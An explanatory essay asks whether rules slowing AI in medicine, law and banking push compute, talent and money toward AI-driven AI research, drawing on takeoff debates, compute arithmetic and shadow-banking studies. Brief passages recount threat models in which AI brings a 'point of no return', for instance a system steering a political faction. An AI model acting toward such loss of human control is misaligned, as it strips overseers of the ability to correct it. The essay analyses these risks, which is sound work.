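# Would institutional friction slow AI in regulated sectors while leaving AI-driven AI research unchecked?

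## The question, its origin and the terms it needs

Institutional friction is the delay or cost that laws, courts, licensing bodies, insurers and professional rules add to the use of a technology. It affects some uses of artificial intelligence more than others. A hospital that wants an AI system to prescribe drugs needs a licensed professional's signature, an insurer willing to cover mistakes and perhaps a regulator's approval, while an AI company can decide largely on its own to have the same model redesign its training code. Some writers on AI risk think that rules holding AI back in hospitals and courts have the perverse effect of pushing computing power and skilled people into building stronger AI, where fewer rules apply.

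The US state of Utah illustrates the friction a hospital might face. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, so the company Doctronic could offer prescription refills by chatbot only because Utah lets officials waive laws for promising AI products, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in January that the waiver required a doctor to check the first 250 renewals in each category of drug and the company to sample a tenth of later ones at random, and that it covered only 190 common medicines. In July, doctors were still reviewing every refill, and eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked Utah to halt the program. Utah has since authorized an AI system to issue first-time prescriptions for acne, but doctors must review every case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*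 (2026).

The pace is different inside AI companies. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, was leading 26% of the company's model research and development by September 2026. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while humans supervise. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put its research organization's use of AI agents at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI paused some training on its latest models after an incident, but says it made that decision itself. Some law applies to this work, but nobody outside the company has to approve each experiment.

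### Terms

Medicine, legal services and banking are regulated sectors, where the law decides who may provide a service or what must be approved first. Friction there often takes the form of a liability barrier, in which the prospect of paying damages deters a firm or professional from using or supplying AI. A doctor who signs a prescription is normally liable for the harm it does. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health-law professor Michelle Mello said it is unclear whether the company behind a prescribing AI would be liable in the same way. She said the courts have not settled the question, mostly because nobody has yet asked them to.

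An admissibility barrier is a rule or practice that stops an institution from accepting an AI output as valid, for example as court evidence or as a prescription. Quality alone does not remove the barrier. Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, but without the waiver, even a correct refill order from the chatbot would not have been lawful. Liability is easier to address with money. Doctronic bought a malpractice policy for its AI, which replaces an open-ended risk with a premium, but insurance does not license the AI to prescribe.

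Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, including by writing code and choosing experiments. Companies often use the term "recursive self-improvement" instead, but they disagree about what it covers. Some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process. Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI model inside its own organization, whether or not it ever releases the model. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the head of OpenAI's coding product on the internal use of one model, Astra. He said it was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while outsiders could not yet use it, and that the jump in productivity had brought some plans forward by six months. This is one executive's account of his own product, but it explains why a company might want to use its best model for research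 before any customer sees it.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Much of the early argument about friction was over whether economic growth is a fair measure of takeoff speed.

### Where the idea came from

In September 2021 two AI safety researchers debated the point in a long written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Paul Christiano's earlier essay "Takeoff Speeds" had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year (the fourth root of 2 is roughly 1.19), while the figure Christiano looked up for the years since 2010 was 3 to 4%. If he was right that takeoff would be slow, AI would be unmistakable in the economic statistics before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

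Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected advanced AI to kill everyone, did not think there would be any such warning in the statistics. He attributed much of the delay between invention and use to "regulatory lag and bureaucratic sclerosis". He argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour would save almost no time. Similarly, laws that stop people from building houses will also stop AI from building them. A company close to building world-ending AI could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but he expected the world to end a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

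Christiano thought it unlikely that the whole world would refuse to build things. He said AI could raise output in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, and he expected hundreds of billions of dollars to be spent on automating AI research as AI development intensified. Yudkowsky answered that bureaucratic obstacles would keep most of the results of that spending out of GDP, though the spending itself might be counted.

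Yudkowsky also said that, if he had to bet, he would expect a sudden jump in AI income to come from "a relatively unregulated industry like Codex", Codex being OpenAI's model for writing software. That fits the view that AI progress concentrates where there is little regulation. But he also said that investment in AI rises fast mainly when AI can earn huge profits that bureaucracy does not effectively prohibit, which fits that view badly. By that reasoning, barriers in medicine or law would leave AI companies with less to spend on everything, including research. This is the revenue effect, and anyone who thinks friction increases AI research has to explain why this effect does not outweigh the increase.

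Toward the end, Christiano tried to sum up Yudkowsky's view that someone might come from nowhere with a model that could end the world, but not with one that earned a lot of money, because regulatory bottlenecks and general sluggishness would prevent it. Yudkowsky accepted this summary and added a technical reason. The dangerous system might be the first to cross a threshold, as a nuclear pile does once each fission sets off more than one further fission. In his account, the threshold makes takeoff sudden, and friction makes it harder to see coming. He did not argue that friction speeds up the research.

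Christiano did give friction a causal role in one case. He thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability, and then became willing. But that friction applies to AI research itself, and the danger comes from removing it all at once.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo criticized this use of GDP and argued that what matters is the "point of no return", the time at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Some set of AI abilities will eventually accelerate GDP growth after a lag, and some set, perhaps a different one, could bring on the point of no return after a lag of its own. Anyone who expects the two events to arrive together has to show that both the abilities and the lags are similar, and Kokotajlo saw no strong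 reason to believe they are.

He described several ways that loss of control could come before faster economic growth. Speeding up a whole economy means automating many jobs, which requires AI that costs less than the workers, but a single system that steers a political faction could cost a million dollars a day and still be worth running. New products also need testing and factories, and may have to displace established institutions protected by high barriers to entry. In another scenario, which he called a "sonic boom" in research tools, each tool helps build the next so quickly that one of them can bring on the point of no return by the time the earlier ones have pushed world growth past 3% a year. He drew a parallel with European expansion, since European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while world growth accelerated only around 1850. He warned against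 relying on that analogy and allowed that growth might accelerate first. He argued that the point of no return and the acceleration in growth can come years apart, in either order.

The slower the approval process in medicine or transport, the less we can learn from economic statistics about what AI laboratories can do. But Kokotajlo's argument depends on friction only as a source of delay. In his scenarios, research accelerates because the AI tools are good, and it would still accelerate if hospitals bought all of them.

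A less apocalyptic tradition also expected AI to change the economy slowly. Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, asked what would follow if AI changed everything except the economy, as he thought computers and smartphones largely had. Verinia (2023) shared his case, under the same title, on a forum where people discuss AI risk. One of its examples was clinical trials, whose cost per patient had risen from $10,000 to $500,000, mostly because of the industry's own dysfunction. One reader there objected to treating a small economic effect as evidence for a sudden takeoff, since AI's abilities could still be growing gradually without much effect on output. The objection is correct, and it applies to a good deal of what people have written since. The slow-economy view has persisted. Conversable Economist (2026) noted that software spending is only about 2% of the US economy, so even free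 software would expand the whole economy by a limited amount, and named organizational and political change among the things that can hold growth back.

After the release of ChatGPT, the discussion turned to politics. *Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, a forum post, predicts that lawyers, doctors, academics and other professionals will see a threat to their jobs and get the state to act. It expects measures such as bans on AI in certain professions, more occupational licensing and liability for model developers. One commenter doubted that any of this would stop AI, arguing that nearly everyone gains from it, that the United States fears losing its lead to China, and that large technology firms need only one friendly branch of government to block a law. The post's author answered that agencies could stretch their existing powers, as one did to halt evictions during the Covid pandemic.

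According to the post, badly aimed rules would slow AI research as well as AI products, which is the opposite of the perverse result. In the replies, its author imagined something closer to that result, a tacit bargain in which the largest companies stay out of the lawyers' business and receive public money and freedom to act as they like elsewhere. One outcome would be more military-style research.

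A comment in another forum discussion finally stated the idea outright. The commenter expected patchwork rules to limit the benefits of AI in some places, and existing law to keep forbidding things like cheap houses and nuclear plants however much AI lowers their cost. The commenter thought a moratorium on the largest training runs would be good but was unlikely, and therefore predicted that the rules that do pass would drive chips and people away from applications and towards research. The commenter would have given up self-driving cars to stave off a dangerous superintelligence, but thought safety advocates were on course for nearly the reverse of that trade. The comment gave no figures to support these predictions. Elsewhere, a forum participant argued the opposite, that restraining deployment slows the most capable AI because it cuts funding.

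### The weak claim and the strong claim

This debate mixes two claims. The weak claim is that regulated sectors adopt AI slowly and AI research moves fast, each for its own reasons. The strong claim is that AI research moves fast partly because regulated sectors adopt AI slowly. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo give reasons for the weak claim, and the forum comment about chips and people makes the strong one.

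Suppose every government dropped its licensing and sign-off requirements for using AI in patient care. AI research would continue at the same pace if only the weak claim holds, but it would slow down if the strong claim holds, because hospitals would start bidding for chips and engineers that the laboratories had been using.

The weak claim alone can produce a very large gap. Christiano, describing how the automation of AI research might accelerate, mentioned doubling times of 12, 6 and then 3 months, which would multiply progress by eight in 21 months. At that pace, if an AI-designed product waits two years for approval, laboratories will have advanced more than eightfold by the time it reaches the market, even if no chips or engineers have moved to other employers. A widening gap between what AI does in the laboratory and what it does in the clinic would be expected under both claims, so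 it is not evidence for the strong one.

The weak and strong claims have different implications for policy. If only the weak claim is true, a medical regulator can judge a prescribing system by its effects on patients. If the strong claim is true, every cautious rule in medicine also does hidden harm in another field, and a regulator who ignores that harm is unknowingly making AI development faster or more dangerous.

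### Four links

The strong claim is a chain, and each link can fail on its own.

1. Slowing: barriers must actually hold back the use of AI in regulated sectors. Slow adoption is not enough, since hospitals may be slow for reasons of cost, habit or bad software.
2. Movement: something must move as a result, whether chips, engineers or money. A blocked project may simply leave an engineer unhired and a data center unbuilt.
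3. Destination: what moves must go to AI research, and AI research must be unchecked when it gets there. When bank rules tightened, some lending moved to shadow banks, which do a bank's work without insured deposits or bank regulation, but the borrower still got a loan. A patient who asks a general chatbot about a rash is a similar case, and adds nothing to AI research.
4. Size: the amount must be large enough to change the speed of AI progress or the risk that comes with it.

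The overall effect is the product of the links in the chain, so it is smaller than any one of them. To use invented numbers, if barriers keep a tenth of the world's AI computing power out of regulated sectors, half of that tenth finds another use, and a third of what moves goes to AI research, then research gains about 1.7% of the total. Whether that matters depends on how strongly progress responds to extra computing power, and on how much research money the same barriers removed by reducing what AI companies could earn.

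## Where blocked AI use could go: the economic reasoning

Suppose a state bars hospitals from using an AI service that reads photographs of skin. If patients turn to a general chatbot instead, that is same-service leakage, in which a customer gets the same service from a provider outside the regulatory perimeter (the line between the activities or firms a rule covers and those it does not). The ban also frees the chips that would have served the hospitals. If an AI company uses them to train its next model, the ban has caused input diversion. But the company has also lost the hospitals' money, so the revenue effect applies too.

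Input diversion increases AI research and the revenue effect reduces it. Leakage has little direct effect on research, but it weakens both other effects, because patients who turn to the chatbot use some of the freed computing power and may pay for it. Patients on a free plan hurt a research budget most, since the company loses the hospital's payment while its chips stay in use. Advertising might recover some of the money. OpenAI was testing ads in the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT in March 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

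### Business that crosses the perimeter

Economists know leakage best from banking. Goodhart (2008) argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* that effective regulation, "one that actually bites", penalizes the firms it covers relative to those just outside its scope, so business moves to unregulated firms. We should therefore expect some leakage from a rule that works. A complete absence of leakage may mean that the rule does nothing, since firms have no reason to leave if it doesn't burden them.

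One of Goodhart's examples was "narrow banking", a proposal to make deposits safe by allowing the banks that take them to hold only safe assets. Safe assets earn less, so a narrow bank can pay its depositors less, and in good times many of them will move their money to a riskier institution that the rule doesn't cover. Goodhart thought his own proposal, to vary banks' capital requirements over time, had the same weakness. He accepted that critics who complain of unfair competition and higher borrowing costs are partly right, and asked where to put the boundary of regulation rather than whether to have one.

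*Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation* (Plantin, 2015) uses a formal model to examine how far this crossing can undo a rule. In the model, people use claims on banks as money. When a bank fails, the damage spreads to businesses that expected payment in those claims. The bank's shareholders bear only part of that damage, so they borrow more than is good for everyone else. A regulator therefore caps the bank's leverage, the fraction of its loans that it funds with such claims.

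In the model, the bank can get round the cap by secretly selling a further stake in the same loans to a money market fund, which raises its cash from the same households. The fund cannot inspect the loans and worries that the bank is unloading bad ones, so it pays a low price. This discount stops some banks from selling to the fund, but a bank that still wants the cash has to transfer more risk to get it. To use invented figures, if depositors would pay a dollar for a given stake and the fund pays 80 cents, the bank must sell 1.25 such stakes to replace each dollar of funding lost to the cap. The households end up bearing more risk than before. Plantin proves that, over a range of caps, tightening the cap leaves the bank exactly as well off and the rest of the economy worse off.

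He concludes that a strict cap may still be the best policy, depending on how much damage bank failures do to the wider economy. If they do little, the best cap is loose enough that no bank evades it, and shadow banking is irrelevant. If they do more, the regulator should loosen the cap until evasion is no longer profitable. If they do a great deal, one of two candidates for the best policy is to set a very tight cap and accept some evasion, because the banks that comply become very safe. Crossing can also begin without a change in the rules, if buyers come to think more highly of the loans. The medical counterpart would be patients coming to trust chatbots more while the law on AI diagnosis stays the same.

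Begenau and Landvoigt, in *Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System*, also find that tighter capital requirements enlarge the shadow banking sector and lead it to borrow more. But in their model, the requirements also take away a subsidy that ordinary banks get from deposit insurance, which eases the competition that pushes shadow banks to take risks. The system as a whole becomes safer. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2022) describes the added shadow-bank risk in their results as economically small compared with the fall in risk at regulated banks. So we can't conclude that total risk rose just because business moved outside the regulated sector.

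Leakage is more limited in medicine and law than in lending. A borrower can spend a shadow bank's money as easily as a bank's. A chatbot can explain a rash, but no pharmacist will accept its prescription. This admissibility barrier keeps part of the service inside the regulatory perimeter, so mostly advice leaks out.

### Why a training run does not replace a diagnosis

In both banking models, the borrower gets a loan either way. Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a provider, place or legal form that a rule does not cover. Legal writing on AI and regulatory arbitrage also deals mainly with the same business under different rules. A company that moves its chatbot to a country with looser rules, for example, still sells a chatbot. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) examines governments that compete through their AI rules and companies that play those governments off against each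 other.

AI research and AI services in regulated sectors are different products with different buyers. Economists call two goods substitutes if people buy more of one when the other becomes expensive or unavailable. If a hospital is not allowed to buy AI diagnoses, it will pay a dermatologist, use older software or make the patient wait. Neither the hospital nor the patient will pay for an AI training run instead. Goodhart's boundary problem depends on customers who want roughly the same thing on both sides of the regulatory boundary, and AI diagnosis and AI research have no such customers. The evidence from banking therefore gives no direct support to the strong claim.

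AI use in regulated sectors and AI-driven AI research can still be connected through the resources they share. A chip that runs a diagnostic model for a hospital can usually run experiments for a laboratory. Automated AI research increases this overlap because much of it involves running existing models as agents, which is close to what the hospital would have paid for. Engineers and investors' money can also move to either activity, though less easily.

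The shared input must also be scarce. If an AI company could always rent more chips at the going price, it would already be running every experiment worth the cost, and a few idle chips at a hospital supplier would change nothing. Those chips help research only if a shortage was holding it back, or if the loss of medical customers makes chips cheaper. Lower prices would also benefit banks, advertisers and software developers, so research would have to compete with them for the freed chips.

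### When research ends up with more compute

Let *C* be the total computing power available to AI companies and *s* the share they use for research. Research compute, the computing power that goes to training models and running experiments, is then

*R* = *s* × *C*.

The rest is inference compute, which serves customers. Input diversion raises *s*, while the revenue effect lowers *C*. If *s* rises by a proportion *g* and *C* falls by a proportion *f*, research compute is multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − *f*), so it grows only if *g* is greater than *f*/(1 − *f*). When the changes are small, this threshold is roughly *f*, so research compute grows only if its share rises by a larger proportion than total compute falls.

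In an illustrative example, 50 of 100 units of computing power go to research, 10 to regulated sectors and 40 to other customers. A new barrier frees 5 of the regulated sectors' units, which are split equally between research and other customers. Research now has 52.5 units, a rise of 5%. Lost revenue later reduces the total by 5%. If the shares stay the same, research then has 0.525 × 95, or about 49.9 units, slightly less than before the barrier. Research would break even if the total fell by about 4.8%.

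Small changes in the assumptions move the answer to either side of 50:

| Assumption | Research share | Total compute | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the freed units go to research, total unchanged | 52.5% | 100 | 52.5 |
| Half go to research, total falls 2.5% | 52.5% | 97.5 | 51.2 |
| Half go to research, total falls 5% | 52.5% | 95 | 49.9 |
| All go to research, total falls 5% | 55% | 95 | 52.3 |
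| A fifth go to research, total falls 5% | 51% | 95 | 48.5 |
| Nobody builds the blocked 5 units, so none move | 52.6% | 95 | 50.0 |

In the last row, research takes a larger share of the total than in the original example of diversion, yet it still has the 50 units it started with. Its share rose only because regulated sectors shrank. A rising share therefore does not show that barriers push compute into research. To show that, one would need to know the amount of research compute and what it would have been without the barriers.

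The barrier cuts customers' units from 50 to 47.5, a fall of 5%. If each unit earns the same and companies buy computing power in proportion to their revenue, the total also falls by exactly 5%. On those assumptions, the fourth row of the table is too generous. Sending all the freed units to research leaves customers with 45, a tenth less than before, so the total falls to 90 and research gets 0.55 × 90, or 49.5 units.

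More generally, if the budget depends entirely on customers, total compute is proportional to 1 − *s*, and research compute is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), which is greatest when *s* is one half. A company that starts below half can increase its research in the long run by moving chips away from customers. Above half, the same move eventually reduces research. For example, if research uses 30 of the original 100 units, moving 2.5 units from customers to research raises research to about 31.3 units after the total has adjusted. If research uses 70, the same move lowers it to about 66.5.

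Regulated customers might also pay more per unit than someone who wants help with a letter, because hospitals and law firms use AI to replace expensive labor. If they pay twice as much, revenue in the original example falls by 12.5%, and research drops to about 45.9 units. But if only half of a company's spending depends on its revenue, the total falls by 2.5% and research still gains about 2.4%, as in the second row.

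A company largely chooses its research share, which the reasoning so far leaves out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing for the company's stock-market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) says Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this will try to protect research and cut something else when money is short. In the example, it could keep research at 50 units after a 5% fall in the total by raising the research share to 52.6%. The revenue effect is therefore weaker than the simple arithmetic suggests, at least until there is little else left to cut.

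### A company that freed its own chips

OpenAI gave a rough picture of where freed compute goes when it closed Sora, its video-generation app, in March 2026, though no law required the closure. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it for both research and commercial work. Input diversion requires chips to be scarce in this way.

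Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company needed to concentrate its compute and product capacity on the next generation of "automated researchers and companies", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. The focus on "automated researchers" is very close to what the strong claim predicts. But Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company wanted the computing power for its coding and enterprise products. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, had also told staff that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business users. These accounts are compatible, since a coding agent can serve both paying customers and OpenAI's own researchers. Nobody has published how the chips were divided, so the case supports only the weak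 conclusion that some, but not all, of the freed computing power went to research.

The Sora example probably also makes diverting chips to research look easier than it would be after a legal barrier. OpenAI closed Sora because it already had a better use for the chips, whereas a legislature could bar AI from hospitals whether or not a laboratory had experiments ready to run.

Dropping one use of AI can also lose a company money from other uses. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal that licensed its characters for Sora. After Sora closed, the deal was off, and Axios reported that no money had ever changed hands. Disney had also agreed to become a major customer for OpenAI's other products, and the two companies then had to reconsider that arrangement.

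### People and money

The same condition holds for talent, where *C* is now the number of people who can do AI research and *s* is the share who do it. But people are less interchangeable than chips. Suppose there are 1,000 of these specialists, of whom 500 work in research and 100 build products for regulated sectors. If a barrier eliminates 50 of those 100 jobs and research laboratories hire 10 of the people who held them, the research workforce grows by 2%. That gain disappears if the worse job market later leads some students to choose other fields, leaving the whole pool about 2% smaller than it would have been. Many of the people who work on a medical product are not in the pool at all. Someone who knows how to connect software to hospital records or get a device approved has skills that an AI laboratory may not want.

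OpenAI's history shows that a company can move its own researchers. Altman told an interviewer that at the time of GPT-3, an early large language model, OpenAI closed projects that were working well, including robotics, to concentrate its compute and researchers on language models. When Sora closed, its research team went on to work on simulating the physical world for robots, which is still AI research but some distance from building systems that do AI research themselves. If AI agents take over more of the laboratories' work, moving people will matter less, because a laboratory can use extra chips for work it once had to hire people to do.

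Investors' money is the easiest of the three to move, which also makes it the hardest to trace. An investor who gives up on a medical AI start-up can buy shares in an AI laboratory, but can also buy government bonds or a block of flats, so the share that reaches AI research might be tiny. The investor may also value the laboratory less, because part of its future income was expected to come from hospitals and law firms. The same rule can therefore make laboratories more attractive relative to medical start-ups but less attractive relative to other investments.

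Expected income matters very much to companies that spend more than they earn. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, citing accounts that a journalist obtained and the Financial Times verified. Revenue from customers could not cover those costs, so the company depended on investors who expected it to earn much more later. In early 2026 it announced $110 billion in new investment, of which $80 billion was to come from Amazon and Nvidia, which sell computing power and chips. Money of this kind was already going to AI, so a rule restricting AI in hospitals does not free it for research, but could reduce how much investors are willing to provide by lowering the income they expect.

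### Why the answer can change with time

In the first months after a barrier appears, total compute can hardly fall because the chips are already installed and the leases signed, so any diversion to research increases the amount of research. Over several years, lost revenue can lead companies to order fewer chips and build fewer data centers, which reduces total compute. This is why research in the illustrative example rises to 52.5 before it falls to 49.9.

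A modest loss of medical or legal customers would not force Anthropic to cancel experiments soon. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it had $131 billion on hand, enough for more than seven years of compute at that rate. But the same filing shows compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash, and the company will need customers or investors to pay for the rest.

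A lasting shortage of chips would weaken the revenue effect further. If factories and power supplies limit how much computing power exists, another buyer takes any order a company cancels, and the total stays at 100 units. That buyer may be a rival laboratory, so diversion can happen between companies as well as within one. It may equally be a bank that wants customer-service agents, in which case research gains nothing.

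Extra research can also pay for itself. If the additional 2.5 units lead to a model that many more people want to buy, revenue from unregulated customers may grow by more than the hospitals would have paid, so the total need not fall. That depends on how much progress a little more research compute produces, and 5% more chips need not mean 5% faster progress.

Investment can also fall before any chips are freed. If a legislature announces a broad ban on AI in medicine and law, investors can lower their valuations of AI laboratories the same day. A data center that depends on new borrowing may lose its financing while hospitals are still using their existing AI systems.

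## Evidence from finance: lending that moved to shadow banks

Models of banking predict that business will move beyond the reach of regulation, but they can't be used to measure how much actually moved. The best measurements come from American home loans after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators tightened the rules for banks, and shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits, took over a large part of the market. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, found that shadow banks nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015.

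A mortgage company of this kind makes a loan, sells it to investors and uses the proceeds to make the next one. Two changes favored such companies in those years. Banks faced heavier regulation, and "fintech" lenders let people complete a whole mortgage application online. Because both happened at once, national figures can't show how much each contributed. It is similarly hard to tell why patients turn to chatbots, because chatbots have improved while medical rules have held back the alternatives.

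### Comparing counties

Buchak and colleagues got around the problem by looking for places where the pressure on banks had grown more than elsewhere. They used four burdens that fell mainly on banks:

- Capital requirements rose, so banks had to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, which costs them more than deposits.
- New international rules, known as Basel III, made it more expensive for banks to hold mortgage servicing rights. These are rights to collect borrowers' monthly payments in return for a fee.
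- Banks faced lawsuits over their mortgage business before and during the crisis.
- The government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, and the lenders it had overseen came under a different supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

These burdens varied by county because the local banks differed. Banks that had been short of capital in 2008, for example, had more to build up. Economists can estimate the effect of the burden by comparing counties, using a method called difference in differences. Suppose that shadow banks' share rose from 25% to 45% in counties with heavily burdened banks, and from 25% to 37% in counties with lightly burdened ones. The 12-point rise in the lightly burdened counties reflects nationwide changes, including better websites. The additional 8-point rise in the heavily burdened counties is the estimated effect of the burden.

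In all the real comparisons, banks cut back in the markets where they faced more regulatory constraints, and shadow banks filled only part of the gap. Some of the loans that banks stopped making were therefore probably never made at all. Similarly, some of the AI use that a barrier blocks can disappear rather than move elsewhere.

The method works only if the two groups of counties would otherwise have changed in the same way, and that may not hold for capital requirements. A county with weak banks in 2008 may also have had a bad housing crash, which would have damaged borrowers' credit and discouraged banks from lending to them regardless of the rules. Using four burdens reduces this doubt somewhat. A housing crash might explain why lending moved where banks lacked capital, but it less plausibly explains a similar shift where lenders changed supervisor.

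*Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019), by one of the same researchers, describes evidence from another market, consumer lending. An accounting change made banks bring more than $600 billion of assets, mostly consumer loans, back onto their balance sheets in 2011, and the affected banks became stricter about personal lending. LendingClub, a website where individual investors funded other people's loans, then received about 25% more applications, for 39% more money, in the counties where those banks operated. The website was also available in the other counties, so better technology alone does not explain the difference.

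### How much of the growth came from regulation

The county comparisons show that regulation moved lending, but not what share of the national growth it caused. In the invented example, the 12 points that every county gained might have come from technology, national rules or both. Dividing up the total requires an estimate of how shadow banks would have fared with the new technology and the old rules, which nobody observed. Buchak and colleagues estimated this with a quantitative model of mortgage lending. In the model, regulation accounts for roughly 60% of shadow banks' growth and technology for roughly 30%.

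An earlier version of the paper, *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017), attributed about 55% of the growth to regulation and about 35% to technology. The five-point difference between versions is small, and regulation comes first in both. But the agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same team produced both estimates with a shared approach. Any model of this kind depends on an estimate of how readily borrowers switch lenders for a lower price or an easier application. If convenience matters less to borrowers than the model implies, technology explains less of the growth and regulation may explain more.

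The effects of regulation and technology may also have depended on each other. Online lenders could grow quickly partly because banks were pulling back, but having online lenders to turn to also helped customers leave banks. A percentage split has to assign that joint effect to one cause or the other.

Some of the growth came from a regulation that raised the price of nonbanks' loans, rather than from burdens on bank lending. Gete and Reher (2020), in *Mortgage Securitization and Shadow Bank Lending*, studied the US Liquidity Coverage Ratio, which requires banks to hold easily sold assets. The rule gave favorable treatment to securities backed by home loans that the Federal Housing Administration insures. Nonbank lenders could then sell those loans for more, which lowered their funding costs, and they loosened their standards and made more of the loans. Gete and Reher attribute 22% of nonbanks'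 growth in mortgage market share over 2013–15 to this channel.

We can't subtract that 22% from the 60%, because the two figures cover different years and come from different methods. But they do show that regulation can cause this shift in two ways. A rule can drive customers away from the firms it covers, or it can make funding cheaper for those firms' competitors. Only the first resembles a hospital barrier that sends patients to chatbots.

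Nonbanks' share of lending to companies had also been growing for a long time. Seru cites research finding that their share of funding for syndicated loans, which several lenders provide together, rose from about 20% in 1992, long before the post-crisis rules, to 70% in 2014. Nonbanks did step in more for loans with higher capital requirements and when capital was scarce, so regulation seems to have strengthened a trend that also had other causes.

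Buchak and colleagues conclude that fintech lenders attracted many borrowers with convenience rather than savings. These lenders charged 14 to 16 basis points more than other lenders, or about $450 a year on a $300,000 mortgage. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at midnight may likewise be avoiding a wait, and might have asked it even if every clinic in town had its own AI. A count of health questions to chatbots will therefore overstate how much leakage the rules have caused.

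Legal risk may have been the most important burden. In later work with a richer model, *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) estimate that constraints such as lawsuits and enforcement actions contributed more to the shift in mortgage lending than higher capital requirements did. Of the causes of that shift, legal risk is the most similar to a liability barrier.

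### The loans that stayed with the banks

The 2022 work also shows that the shift to shadow banks stopped at the conforming limit, the size of the largest mortgage that US government-sponsored enterprises will buy. A lender can make a loan below the limit and sell it almost at once. Larger loans, known as jumbo mortgages, have been much harder to sell since the crisis, so the lender usually has to keep them until the borrower repays. Banks can fund these loans with deposits, which shadow banks don't have.

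Shadow banks gained 30% of the market in conforming loans between 2008 and 2017. They gained little in jumbo loans, where banks' share stayed close to 80% or above. Banks' share jumps by 30 percentage points at the conforming limit, probably because loans above the limit are harder to sell. If the cause were that rich people prefer banks, the share would rise gradually with loan size, because borrowers just above the limit are hardly richer than those just below it.

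Buchak and colleagues also compared banks with one another. At the limit, the market share of banks with plenty of capital jumps by about 10%. These banks face the same regulation as banks with little capital, so the jump can be explained by their room to hold loans on their balance sheets rather than by differences in regulation.

When banks were short of that room, jumbo lending shrank. Its share of new mortgages fell from about 28% in 2007 to 9% in 2009, and recovered to 30% by 2014. Interest rates on jumbo loans were high relative to conforming loans when few people were getting them, which suggests that lenders had pulled back rather than that demand had fallen. Shadow banks did not fill this gap, even though borrowers were willing to pay higher rates.

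When their capital ran low, banks themselves kept lending by making more of the kind of loans they could sell and keeping fewer. They already sold more than half of the loans they made. Buchak and colleagues used their model to estimate the effect of raising capital requirements to 9%. The loans that banks keep would fall by 88%, but total bank lending would fall by only 25%, because banks would sell more of the loans they make. Total mortgage lending, including by shadow banks, would fall by 10%. Britain has no large market where lenders can sell mortgages, so the researchers would expect the same rule to cut lending there by substantially more.

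### Losses that returned to the banks

A bank can move a loan off its books and still bear the risk. Before 2007, large banks set up legal entities called conduits, which bought long-term assets such as mortgage securities and raised the money by selling short-term debt, mostly to money market funds. The assets typically lasted three to five years and the debt 30 days or less, so a conduit had to keep selling new debt to pay off the old. By July 2007 conduits had $1.3 trillion of this debt outstanding, twice as much as in January 2004. The debt was the largest money market instrument in the United States, ahead of Treasury bills.

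The money market funds bought the conduits' debt because the banks had promised to pay if a conduit couldn't. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) shows how the banks wrote these promises to save capital. Under the rules, a bank that gave a full credit guarantee needed as much capital as if it still held the assets. A "liquidity guarantee" required at most a tenth as much, because it did not apply once the assets were in default. But the contracts defined default by something that changed slowly, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments, so the debt nearly always came due, and the bank paid, before the assets counted as in default. For example, if a bank needed $8 of shareholders' money to hold $100 of loans, it would need at most 80 cents once the loans were in a conduit, and it would bear almost the same risk.

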